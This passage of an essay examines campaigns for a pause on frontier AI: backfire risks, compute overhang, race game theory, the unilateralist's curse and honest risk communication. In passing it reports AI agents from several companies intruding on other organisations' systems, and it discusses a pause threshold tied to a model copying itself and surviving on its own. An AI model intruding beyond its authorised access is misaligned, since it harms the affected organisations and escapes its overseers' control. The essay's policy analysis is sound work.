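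A real campaigner can't do this sum precisely, because nobody can measure a half-point change in the chance of a future law. But she can ask whether campaigning now makes a later pause more or less likely, and in this example the answer matters more than anything she could learn about the pause itself.

### Bostrom's list

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence lists fourteen ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire.

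| | Harms of a pause | Harms of a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | It comes too early, and people refuse to pause again when it matters; or it never ends | Nobody heeds the warnings, nothing bad happens, and people stop listening |
| Rivals | Work moves abroad, underground or into the armed forces; countries cheat, or accuse each other of cheating | Governments notice how valuable AI is and race harder |
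| Government | Enforcing the pause takes a powerful system of control | Pressure to act produces costly rules that do not reduce the danger |
| Industry and technology | Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends; dangers that better AI could have reduced last longer | Companies close ranks, play down the risk and sideline safety researchers |
| Public mood | A recession makes people gloomy and quarrelsome | Opinion polarises, and some supporters become extremists |

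A campaign for a pause can do harm even if it fails, as most campaigns do. If a campaign raises the chance of a pause by one percentage point, a harm the campaign is certain to cause counts as much as a harm from the pause that is a hundred times as large.

The harms of a pause also depend on who imposes it. Bostrom is least worried about a leading company that uses its lead to take more care. This kind of pause requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium is riskier, especially if it exempts national security, because the work may then move to military laboratories that outsiders can't inspect. A worldwide prohibition could cover those laboratories, but only with inspections so strict that they would be dangerous themselves.

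Bostrom also thinks that a moratorium driven by mass hostility to AI is more likely to last too long than one that officials design for practical reasons. If he is right, campaigners who want superintelligence built eventually should not teach people that building it is inherently wrong, because that message could help bring about the kind of pause that lasts too long.

If computing power builds up during a pause, the first model trained afterwards might be far more capable than any that people had learned to live with. If algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year, then after a three-year halt to training a developer could get 27 times as much out of the same chips, and 81 times as much if it had also tripled its stock of them. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a global pause and took part in the 2023 debate, called this jump in capability the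 one major potential harm of the policy. One remedy she mentioned is to raise the permitted size of training runs on a schedule, though that would pace development rather than pause it. Another remedy is to ban some research, as Scher and colleagues' treaty would.

In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Hendrycks would exempt narrow models, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

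Whether Hodak is right depends mainly on how long the pause lasts. Suppose a dangerous training run takes 100,000 chips today. Inspectors can find a building that holds that many, at least from its electricity bill. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the same run will take about 400 chips in five years and 15 in eight, and inspectors would have to search ordinary offices. His objection is therefore weak against a two-year pause but strong against an indefinite one. Governments could slow the fall in the number of chips needed by restricting research on algorithms, but then they would have to monitor scientists as well as data centres.

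### What followed the 2023 letter

The open letter of March 2023 is the best available test of whether campaigning for a pause does harm. Its signatories did not get the pause they asked for, and no catastrophe followed. If failed warnings destroy credibility, we would expect people to have stopped listening to them.

The public does not seem to have lost interest in a pause. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) that about 60 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause in 2023. In the Wall Street Journal's 2026 poll, 63 per cent favoured a pause. The questions differ, but there is no sign that support has collapsed. Hendrix points out that in the months before the autumn polls, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' systems. These incidents helped the campaigners, and without them the public might well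 have lost interest.

Governments also acted soon after the letter, though none ordered a pause. In October 2023 President Biden required developers to share the results of safety tests with the federal government. The next month 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and Britain founded an institute to study them. Roussel and colleagues say that expert warnings triggered these actions. The letter may deserve some of the credit, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just astonished many people, and politicians would probably have paid attention anyway. Some of the gains were also lost when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

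Amodei blames some of the campaigners for a backlash. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that some of the least sensible voices seemed to him to have become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He said they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought it was clear even then that the issue would become polarised and therefore gridlocked. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a false narrative and said that Amodei used words like "quasi-religious" to dismiss anyone much more worried than himself.

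Washington did turn away from safety, but a new president and the money that AI had begun to make, among other things, may also have caused this. If the campaigners did cause a backlash, it was short. Eight months after that essay, Amodei himself was asking the industry to slow down, and most Republicans in most polls agreed that AI was moving too fast. The worry about gridlock is harder to dismiss. Legislators sometimes find it easier to agree on issues that few voters are watching, and Trump has blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject.

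Two months after the letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But by Hendrycks's account, the companies spent years defeating the limited technical regulation he originally wanted, and he now calls for "a more blunt intervention". If he is right, moderate requests also provoked resistance, and campaigners would have gained little by asking for less.

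It is also hard to show that the letter made governments race harder. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, argued that governments hardly needed campaigners to tell them AI was powerful when companies were investing billions in it. Earlier warnings may have done more damage. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about dangerous AI, and they joined the race partly because they thought careful people should be in it. A minister who hears that AI could kill everyone may likewise conclude that his country needs to have it first. One supporter of a pause therefore suggested explaining that the ability to do indiscriminate harm does not work as a deterrent. An engineered virus, for example, could kill millions but would not help a country defend its border.

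A campaign for a pause could lead to bad law, though the letter provides little evidence of this danger because so little law followed it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei argues that rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, because nobody yet knew what form those risks would take. He therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety tests, and only now wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. The limit proposed in the letter supports his argument, since a permanent ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have forbidden models that people now use every day without disaster. However, the signatories had asked for only a temporary halt.

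In the 2023 debate, an anonymous researcher at a large AI company opposed public campaigns mainly because public pressure may lead companies to do the safety work that looks best instead of the work that helps most. Governments may do the same, as when they banned plastic straws. For example, the public might turn against reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Heavy rules on that method might then push companies towards letting AI systems improve themselves, which the researcher thought would be much worse. This is a serious worry for demands about particular training methods, but less so for a demand to stop training, which is harder to satisfy with a show of effort.

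### Asking early or waiting

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. Using them to solve such problems would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

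He is probably right about the research, but governments also benefit from time, and by his own account they needed more of it. In his June essay, he compares them to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, and complains that the first serious policies are at least a year behind the technology. A pause in 2023 could have given governments that year, although they might have wasted it without a visible danger to focus their attention.

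The researcher Carl Shulman had a related reason for not signing the 2023 letter. He thought a pause would achieve much more later, and that an early one, especially a voluntary one, might use up the opportunity. He would rather have spent political effort on alignment research and on helping governments supervise companies. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum later put the point more starkly, saying that society might get only one chance at a pause.

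Elmore called that claim "asinine". She argued that a pause becomes more popular as people get used to the idea, and that nobody can time a demand so that it succeeds at the right moment. Anyone who wants a pause at any date therefore has to start asking now. David Manheim had made a similar point in the 2023 debate, saying that arms control treaties take years to begin negotiating and three or four more to conclude. If a pause takes five years to win, a campaign that starts two years before the danger arrives will succeed three years too late.

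Events after 2023 support Elmore on one point, since an unsuccessful request did not stop people from asking again. By late 2026, Hendrycks thought that politicians could discuss a pause openly in Washington. But Shulman was worried about pausing too early, and his view remains untested because there has been no pause. They could both be right if early requests make a later pause more likely but an early pause makes it less likely. In that case, campaigners should start early, even though it would be better if the pause itself came later.

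She can avoid this awkward position by campaigning early for a conditional pause, which would begin only once a set condition was met. The anonymous researcher recommended this in 2023. In one version, a company would have to stop when its model could complete 80 per cent of the steps needed to copy itself and survive on its own, with 80 per cent reliability. The researcher expected such a rule to win much wider support, because most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and because no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. The pause would also come when researchers had better models to study and when governments, having seen the evidence, were more willing to make it last. In the example with the two pauses, this kind of campaign would make the later, better one more likely.

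One drawback of a conditional pause is that it is harder to explain than an unconditional one. The researcher guessed that a public campaign can get across about five words, and expected the public to demand an unconditional pause whatever the experts preferred. "Stop if tests show danger" fits that limit but leaves out who runs the tests. Some campaigners would divide the work, with protesters demanding an outright halt while quieter groups negotiate something narrower. Elmore gives an example from animal welfare, where one charity publicly attacks the meat producer Tyson Foods while another praises its investment in meat grown without animals. The researcher doubted that this would work for AI, where even the quieter groups can't agree on what to ask for.

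The other drawback is that the tests may fail. A commenter in the debate compared relying on them to walking towards a cliff in thick mist and planning to stop at the last moment. Developers don't know which capabilities would be catastrophic, and a model may do harm before anyone has tested it. Stopping also takes time, because thousands of employees have to comply, foreign governments have to agree, and somebody has to keep the model from being stolen. These are good reasons to set the threshold low and pass the law well before any model reaches it. They also mean a campaigner for a conditional pause needs to start almost as early as Elmore does.

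### Whether rivals would stop

Even a well-timed campaign might restrain only careful developers. A 2023 essay in TIME described the fear that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one, for example in China, may shape the future instead. Roussel and colleagues cite a later version of this argument from the American Enterprise Institute, which noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

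People who make this objection often assume that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* illustrates the dilemma with a nuclear arms race. A country loses 1 by building the weapons, but can take 2 from a rival that has none. A country that builds alone gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. Building is the better choice in either case, but both countries end up worse off than if neither had built. Using the weapons is a different game. Because the victim would strike back, neither country wants to attack unless it expects to be attacked, which makes the game a stag hunt.

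Landemore and Tang think that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt too, because the winner might be ruined along with everyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it makes war between great powers more likely, since the losing side has a reason to fight before its rival succeeds. Landemore and Tang add that there is a domestic race inside the international one. American companies and officials resist binding rules at home by saying that China would win, so an agreement between the two countries would also remove the main excuse for racing at home.

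Whether the race is a stag hunt, however, depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing. Roussel and colleagues built a model to find the threshold. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and in the harshest version losing is worth 0. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which reduces each state's payoff by *C*.

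Suppose the two are equally capable. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. On one of the paper's settings, a state that races against one that pauses wins 82 per cent of the time, so racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*).

This is less than 0.5 if *C* is above about 1.6. Each state then prefers to pause if the other does. A state will pause while the other races only if *C* is above about 8.9. Between those two figures the race is a stag hunt, and each state's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to pause. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the lower figure would fall from 1.6 to 0.8.

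The same formulas give the following results when one state is ahead.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Catastrophe as bad as winning is good | Twice as bad | Ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no leader) | Both race | Each does what it expects the other to do | Both pause |
| 73% | Both race | Both race | Both pause |
| 88% | Both race | The leader pauses and the other races | Both pause |

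Two equal states could agree to pause. A modest lead, shown in the middle column, is the worrying case, because the state behind gains more by racing and the agreement fails. If the lead is large, the leader is safe enough to pause and the other state tries to overtake it, which is what opponents of a pause fear.

The model also makes pausing look more attractive than it would be in reality. In the model, a state that pauses can still win without any risk, so "pausing" means slow and perfectly safe development. If a pause stopped development, a state that raced alone would be sure to win. Racing would then be worthwhile until *C* reached about 2.3, even if states valued the halt as highly as a 50% chance of winning. The model leaves out elections too, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a ruling party may care more about the next election than about its country's long-term interest.

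Still, anyone who thinks extinction would be at least ten times as bad as winning would be good should expect well-informed governments to want a pause. But governments act on what they believe. Roussel and colleagues think losing control has been seen as increasingly bad since 2023, and campaigners can strengthen that view. A campaign that persuades only one government could do harm, however. Suppose one of two equal states thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, while the other thinks it would be only as bad as winning would be good. By the same formulas, the first will pause, and the second will race and probably win. An American campaigner therefore has good reason to ask for a pause that begins when China joins, and to care what Chinese scientists tell their officials about the danger.

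### When many groups decide separately

Dozens of organisations now campaign about AI, and each decides for itself what to demand and when. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how, when any member of a well-meaning group can act alone, the most optimistic member can end up deciding for the rest. In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows.

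The problem grows with the size of the group. Suppose a harmful act has a true value of −1, and people's estimates of that value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the act beneficial. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50 per cent in a group of four and 82 per cent in a group of ten.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies the curse to groups that campaign to protect AI systems which may be able to suffer. In its example, it is too early to make the subject a political issue, and each of ten groups has a 90 per cent chance of recognising this. Even if nine hold back, the tenth can go ahead alone. The chance that at least one group makes that mistake is 65 per cent. It would fall to 26 per cent if all ten had their plans criticised by colleagues and outsiders, and so cut their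 error rate to 3 per cent.

Public speech sometimes fits this pattern, since a single group can publish a dangerous recipe or stage a stunt that makes the whole movement look ridiculous, and the others can't undo it. A demand for a pause is different, because it achieves nothing unless other people take it up. If it took three of the ten groups making the same mistake to turn the subject political, the chance of that happening would fall from 65 to 7 per cent, assuming the groups erred independently. Legislators would then have to be mistaken as well. A pause is also already debated nationally in the United States, so one more group's silence would not keep it out of politics.

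The unilateralist's curse describes the companies better. Each developer judges for itself whether its next model is safe enough, and if they all mean well, the one with the lowest estimate of the danger goes first, without needing the others to agree. Bostrom and colleagues also include cases in which one member can block what the others want, as when a single country vetoes a United Nations resolution. A worldwide pause could fail in the same way if one capable state refused to join.

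Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in such situations should be less willing to act alone. One way to follow it is to imagine that everyone else has considered the same act and rejected it, and then ask whether it still seems wise. A campaigner could also ask other groups why they have not done what she is planning, since she may learn of a drawback she had missed.

She should not give them a veto, though. If ten groups, each right 90 per cent of the time, all had to agree before any of them acted, a campaign that would do good would go ahead only 35 per cent of the time. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone has usually turned out well, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle.

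One of their own examples shows why public campaigning deserves more freedom than most unilateral acts. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion. By their account, he told nobody at first, but when war broke out he confided in colleagues, and this triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project and spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. That campaign could succeed only by persuading other people, whereas they could use his discovery once he had shared it, whether or not he still thought they should.

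## What campaigners should say about uncertainty

A campaigner who thinks there is a 10% chance that frontier AI will cause a catastrophe may have only a few seconds on the evening news to say so. "AI will kill us all" is shorter than an accurate statement of her view, and an editor is more likely to use it.

Climate scientists have faced this problem too. In a 1989 interview with the magazine *Discover*, the climatologist Stephen Schneider called it a "double ethical bind". As scientists, they had to tell the whole truth, including every doubt. But they also wanted to prevent a disaster, and for that they needed public support and therefore media coverage, so they had to offer frightening scenarios and "make little mention of any doubts". Schneider said each of them had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", and added, "I hope that means being both."

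Schneider's critics treated this as a licence to exaggerate. In 1996 Julian Simon, an economist who thought environmentalists were far too gloomy, wrote in the newsletter of the American Physical Society that Schneider had told scientists to "consider stretching the truth". Schneider had not said this, and he replied that even his real words were misleading as his critics quoted them, because they almost always cut the last line. He had been complaining that interviews were too short to explain either the caveats or the dangers. He recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and publishing a range of longer accounts, from newspaper articles to books, where anyone who had heard the short version could find the rest.

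In Schneider's full quotation, "we have to" can express either a complaint or a recommendation, so it is not quite as easy to see that he was attacking sound bites as ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) says. His later advice is clearer, but most people won't look it up, so the short version has to be fair on its own.

### Lies, omissions and overconfidence

Lying is saying something you believe is false, intending others to believe it. The sentence Simon attributed to Schneider was false, but it was a lie only if Simon knew that. Quoting Schneider's real words without the last line misleads by selection, because every word is genuine but the reader still gets the wrong idea. Simplifying also leaves things out, but a listener who later learns them has no reason to change her mind. For example, "Burning coal warms the planet" leaves out a lot of physics but doesn't mislead anyone.

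Someone who thinks a catastrophe is 60 per cent likely but says it will happen is claiming to know something she only more or less believes. A campaigner who puts the risk at 10 per cent has less excuse for saying that AI will kill us all, because she thinks that is probably false.

### A slogan and a 20 per cent doubt

Slogans are harder to judge, because a demand like "Pause AI" can't be true or false. Elmore, who also organises protests, argued about this in 2023 with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. The user jacobjacob published their conversation on LessWrong as *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles had been to one of her protests with a sign that said "Careful Now", partly because he couldn't think of anything else he fully endorsed that would fit on a sign. He said it felt "almost dishonest" to yell for a policy when he thought there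 was at least a 20 per cent chance that it would make things worse.

Elmore answered that listeners draw a conclusion "a level or two above" the policy. They hear "Pause AI" and decide that AI is dangerous, that there is a solution that doesn't involve building it, and that supporting this solution is feasible. In her view, a slogan leaves out detail without becoming incorrect, and a campaigner can support a broad aim while being unsure how best to achieve it.

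A 20 per cent doubt does not by itself make the demand dishonest. A surgeon can sincerely recommend an operation that leaves one patient in five worse off, if the other four gain enough. She would be dishonest if she hid the risk or denied it when asked. Miles's objection therefore works only if people take shouting as a sign of certainty. Elmore thinks people simply take a protest to mean that the protesters find something unacceptable. Neither had evidence about what passers-by conclude.

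Elmore's defence also works only if listeners actually hear the broad message, the campaigner believes it, and nobody with power acts on the narrow one. Her own experience counts against the first condition. She had thought "Meta, don't share your model weights" was a simple message (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model), but it caused a surprising amount of confusion. Someone on Twitter even implied that she was racist for supposedly thinking foreign companies couldn't build equally powerful models.

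Legislators may also take a slogan literally. Miles feared that people would read "Pause AI" as a halt to all AI, including specialised systems that could save many lives. Elmore replied that she did mean to pause development and deployment, though she qualified this with "I think". The two had different laws in mind. "Pause Frontier AI", which came up in their conversation, would prevent much of this misunderstanding.

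Miles had come to think that a pause would be better than no pause, but he wasn't convinced that campaigning for one would do good. Elmore knew a fellow organiser who was unsure about the pause but more confident that campaigning for it was right. The organiser's position is harder to defend than Miles's. He may have good reasons, such as drawing attention to the danger, but he is asking people to want something that he is not sure they should want. He could ask them to pay attention to the danger instead, or tell them about his doubts.

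Miles also worried that a campaigner may choose a phrasing because it is persuasive, forget why she chose it, and end up believing it. Elmore thought that people could switch between arguing and inquiring, and that some of her friends were too scrupulous about it. She said that most of the world's people favour caution, and the published text has a note that the polls she had in mind were of Americans. The note corrects a mistake that had helped her case, which is a small piece of evidence that a campaigner can keep arguing separate from inquiring.

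### Advocates and honest brokers

Elmore also said she was not very concerned if people came away with a view of AI biased towards danger. She wanted them to have accurate ideas, but she had little time and put the warning first.

The political scientist Roger Pielke offers a partial defence of this in *The Honest Broker* (2007). An advocate tries to narrow people's choice to her preferred option, while an honest broker sets out all the options and lets them choose. If a visitor asks where to eat, an advocate recommends one restaurant and an honest broker hands over a guide to all of them. Pielke thinks democracies need both, but he objects to advocates posing as neutral experts, which he calls stealth issue advocacy.

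By this standard, a campaigner for a pause doesn't have to present the arguments against one, because her audience knows which side she is on and the companies have the money to make their own case. But she still can't make false claims about the alternatives. Elmore may talk mainly about danger, but if she learns that her listeners think AI has no benefits, she should correct them.

Scientists who campaign have a stricter duty, because people trust them as experts. According to Stanford University's *Schneider ponders whether scientists should advocate public policy* (2001), Schneider asked an audience whether "scientific advocate" was a contradiction in terms. He thought people would have said yes twenty years earlier but had since become more tolerant, up to a point. He wanted scientists to warn their audiences that science can address what could happen and how likely it is, but that deciding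 what to do about it is a choice of values. He also wanted them to say which of their probabilities were subjective. Most estimates of the probability of extinction through AI are subjective.

An AI scientist who says we must pause because there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe is combining a forecast with a value judgement. In one of Bostrom's models, which starts from the same 20 per cent, the best choice is to wait eight months. The scientist's values may well be better than the values assumed in the model, but her expertise doesn't show that.

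### Five rules for both sides

Some rules for honest campaigning follow from these cases. They should apply as strictly to people who promise cures and abundance as to people who warn of extinction. For each rule, the table gives an example from each side that breaks it.

| Rule | Someone who wants a pause | Someone who opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Assert only what you believe | "AI will kill us all," from someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent | "AI will cure cancer by 2035," from someone who gives it one chance in three |
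| Say how sure you are | "AI could end humanity" | "AI could end disease" |
| Present an extreme case as extreme | A film of a machine-made plague, introduced as "what is coming" | "Your children will live for a thousand years" |
| Name the costs of your proposal | "A pause gives us time to make AI safe" | "Every day of delay costs 170,000 lives" |
| Correct helpful misunderstandings | A mother supports a pause because she thinks it will switch off her son's chatbot, and the campaigner thanks her | A patient opposes a pause because he thinks it will stop his drug trial, and the lobbyist thanks him |

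People can honestly assert only what they believe, so a movement can't give all its members one script. Yudkowsky and Soares can honestly use the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because they think it is very likely true. A supporter who puts the risk at 10 per cent can recommend the book but can't repeat the title as her own view. She could carry a sign that says "Don't gamble with our lives", because she thinks developing frontier AI is a gamble.

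*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) recounts a Buddhist tale about a hare who is hit on the head by a falling fruit, concludes that the earth is coming to an end, and runs. The other hares follow, then deer, buffalo, elephants and tigers, all repeating his claim. Only the first hare felt anything, and the number of animals running adds nothing to his evidence. Investors can follow one another towards a promised cure in the same way.

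A campaigner who says that AI "could" cause a catastrophe might mean one chance in ten or one in a billion, and listeners will supply their own figure. If she has an estimate, she can state it briefly, as in "I think there is about one chance in ten." If she doesn't, she can say that she doesn't know how likely a catastrophe is but thinks it likely enough to justify a halt.

In the sentence about 170,000 lives, the opponent counts every death as a result of delay and leaves out the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. The campaigner's sentence leaves out the people who might die waiting for a treatment, and the possibility that researchers would waste the pause. She can say instead, "A pause may delay some cures, and I think we should accept that." Neither side can fit all this on a placard, but it belongs in any speech, leaflet or web page that people might use to make up their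 minds.

The last rule is the most demanding because it requires a campaigner to give up support she won without dishonesty. She can't track down every mistake, but she can correct the ones she comes across and should change a leaflet that keeps causing them.

A campaigner might object that these rules restrict her while her opponents exaggerate freely, and that if the danger is real, people could die because she lost the argument. The objection is serious if honesty makes people much less persuasive, and psychologists have partly tested whether it does.

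### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 participants in all. In the first, people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only a single figure, for instance 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how far they trusted the number and the people who had produced it.

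In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test during the Covid pandemic. They asked 10,519 people in 12 countries about the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care (17 per cent, with a range from 10 to 34). They also asked 2,309 people in Britain about daily deaths. Half of them read an estimate for the past week and half read a forecast for the next. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much trust fell compared with the group that saw a single figure. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

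| Study | Trust in the number, with a range | Trust in the number, with a vague statement | Trust in the source, with a range | Trust in the source, with a vague statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments pooled | −0.15 | −0.55 | None detected | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 | None detected | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | None detected | −0.25 | None detected | None detected |

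Giving a range slightly reduced trust in the number but did not detectably reduce trust in the people behind it. A vague statement that the figure might be wrong reduced trust more. These results held for forecasts as well as current figures, and for immigration, where people who liked immigrants and people who disliked them reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way. In a further test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate made it seem less certain but did not measurably reduce trust in the figure or the statisticians.

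In the studies by Kerr and colleagues, admitting uncertainty never increased trust, so a campaigner shouldn't expect it to. Kerr and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a range around forecast Covid deaths reduced people's trust in scientists. A 2019 review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes research in which between 25 and 49 per cent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and between 8 and 20 per cent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

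The experiments in the table used figures based on data or scientific models, though some of the ranges were wide, such as 371 to 1,081 for a forecast of 591 deaths a day. Nobody seems to have tested how people respond to a protester who says, on her own judgement, that the chance of extinction is between 1 and 30 per cent. They might take such a range as an admission that she has no idea. The experiments also measured trust, not whether people signed a petition. Still, they are good evidence that admitting doubt doesn't always ruin a speaker's credibility, and they suggest that "about one in ten, though it could be as low as one in fifty" is better than "of course, nobody really knows".

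### Amodei's advice and the word "doomer"

In the January 2026 essay in which he blamed some campaigners for a backlash, Amodei gave three pieces of advice on discussing risk: avoid "doomerism", acknowledge uncertainty and intervene as surgically as possible. He acknowledged uncertainty himself, conceding that AI might advance more slowly than he expected and that the dangers might never appear. But he also wrote that nothing in the essay was meant to "communicate certainty or even likelihood", which is the kind of vague admission that did worst in the experiments. He had given a probability before, and if he had one in mind here, readers would have learned more from the number.

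His third piece of advice was to keep regulation limited until there was stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger, because regulations can backfire and the people they coerce may turn out to be right about the risks. When he asked for slower development that September, he could point to new evidence, including the attack by OpenAI's agents. He had said beforehand what kind of evidence would change his mind. Campaigners could usefully do the same, for example by naming the test results that would persuade them to end a pause.

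Amodei used "doomerism" to mean believing that doom is inevitable, and also thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". Häggström calls this a straw man. He asks how anyone could discuss a company's plan to build "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is Amodei's own phrase, without sounding like science fiction. The theory behind the fear is that gaining power would be useful to an AI with almost any goal, and Häggström also objects to the word "inevitably" in Amodei's account of it. Amodei's answer to the theory was partly that people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often neat arguments about them turn out to be wrong. Häggström replied that if Amodei's experience shows that the argument fails, Amodei should explain how.

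Häggström is right about the label. It covers both people who think extinction is certain and people who think it has a 10 per cent chance, and the second group is no more pessimistic than Amodei. Amodei's appeal to experience deserves some weight, because practical work teaches people to distrust neat theories. But experience doesn't settle the matter, because Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, and Irving, who was chief scientist of a government institute that tests models, both gave high estimates of the danger.

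Häggström is less careful with the labels he applies to others. He writes that Amodei and Bostrom each published an argument for "accelerationism", although many of Bostrom's scenarios recommend waiting for years. Calling people "doomers" or "accelerationists" encourages an audience to judge them before it has heard what they believe. Campaigners who want their own views reported accurately should describe other people's views in words those people would accept.

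### Which dangers to talk about

Even an accurate warning about extinction may do harm if it draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. Jecker and colleagues, who work in bioethics, argue that extinction makes headlines and crowds out concern about biased systems, the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and dangers from other sources, such as drug-resistant infections. They also think that the people most worried about the far future are too alike to speak for humanity. They still want people to take extinction seriously, "alongside other urgent ethics concerns".

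*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts AI companies with the tobacco companies of the 1950s, which protected themselves by sowing doubt about a proven danger. In Kayser-Bril's view, AI companies protect themselves by flooding the debate with possible future dangers. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* examines, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and discuss "actual risks" instead. The editors assumed that extinction is not an actual risk, which is the point in dispute. They were more confident than the evidence allows, as is a campaigner who says that extinction is certain.

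In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories about AI as an existential risk make people care less about its present harms. In three preregistered experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to four groups. Three groups each read five news items, on AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. Stories about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but had no consistent effect on worries about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. People in every group considered these present harms more likely than such a disaster.

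One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment found no such drop. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the findings but criticized Hoes for announcing them with the phrase "sci-fi doom", which dismisses one of the two worries she was comparing.

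These experiments contradict the claim that hearing about extinction makes people indifferent to other harms, at least shortly afterwards. They don't fully resolve Jecker and colleagues' concern, because even if people can worry about both, legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, and extinction may take up more of each than it should. Campaigners can reduce this danger by supporting laws against present harms, or at least by never calling those harms trivial.

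Some campaigners would prefer to talk about present harms anyway, because they think it works better. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups of respondents.

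The study ranks messages against each other and doesn't measure whether any of them changes minds. A message about extinction could rank last and still persuade people, and such messages were slightly persuasive in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. People in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the risk of losing them with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

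An honest campaigner would also have trouble following this advice. A pause on frontier AI would not stop children from using today's chatbots, so "Pause AI to protect your kids" encourages the mother's mistake. A campaigner who cares about children should also ask for a law on chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as news reports of teenagers' suicides, "regardless of how common they may be". They explain that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. Choosing a story because it will make people overestimate a danger is misleading, even if every detail is true.

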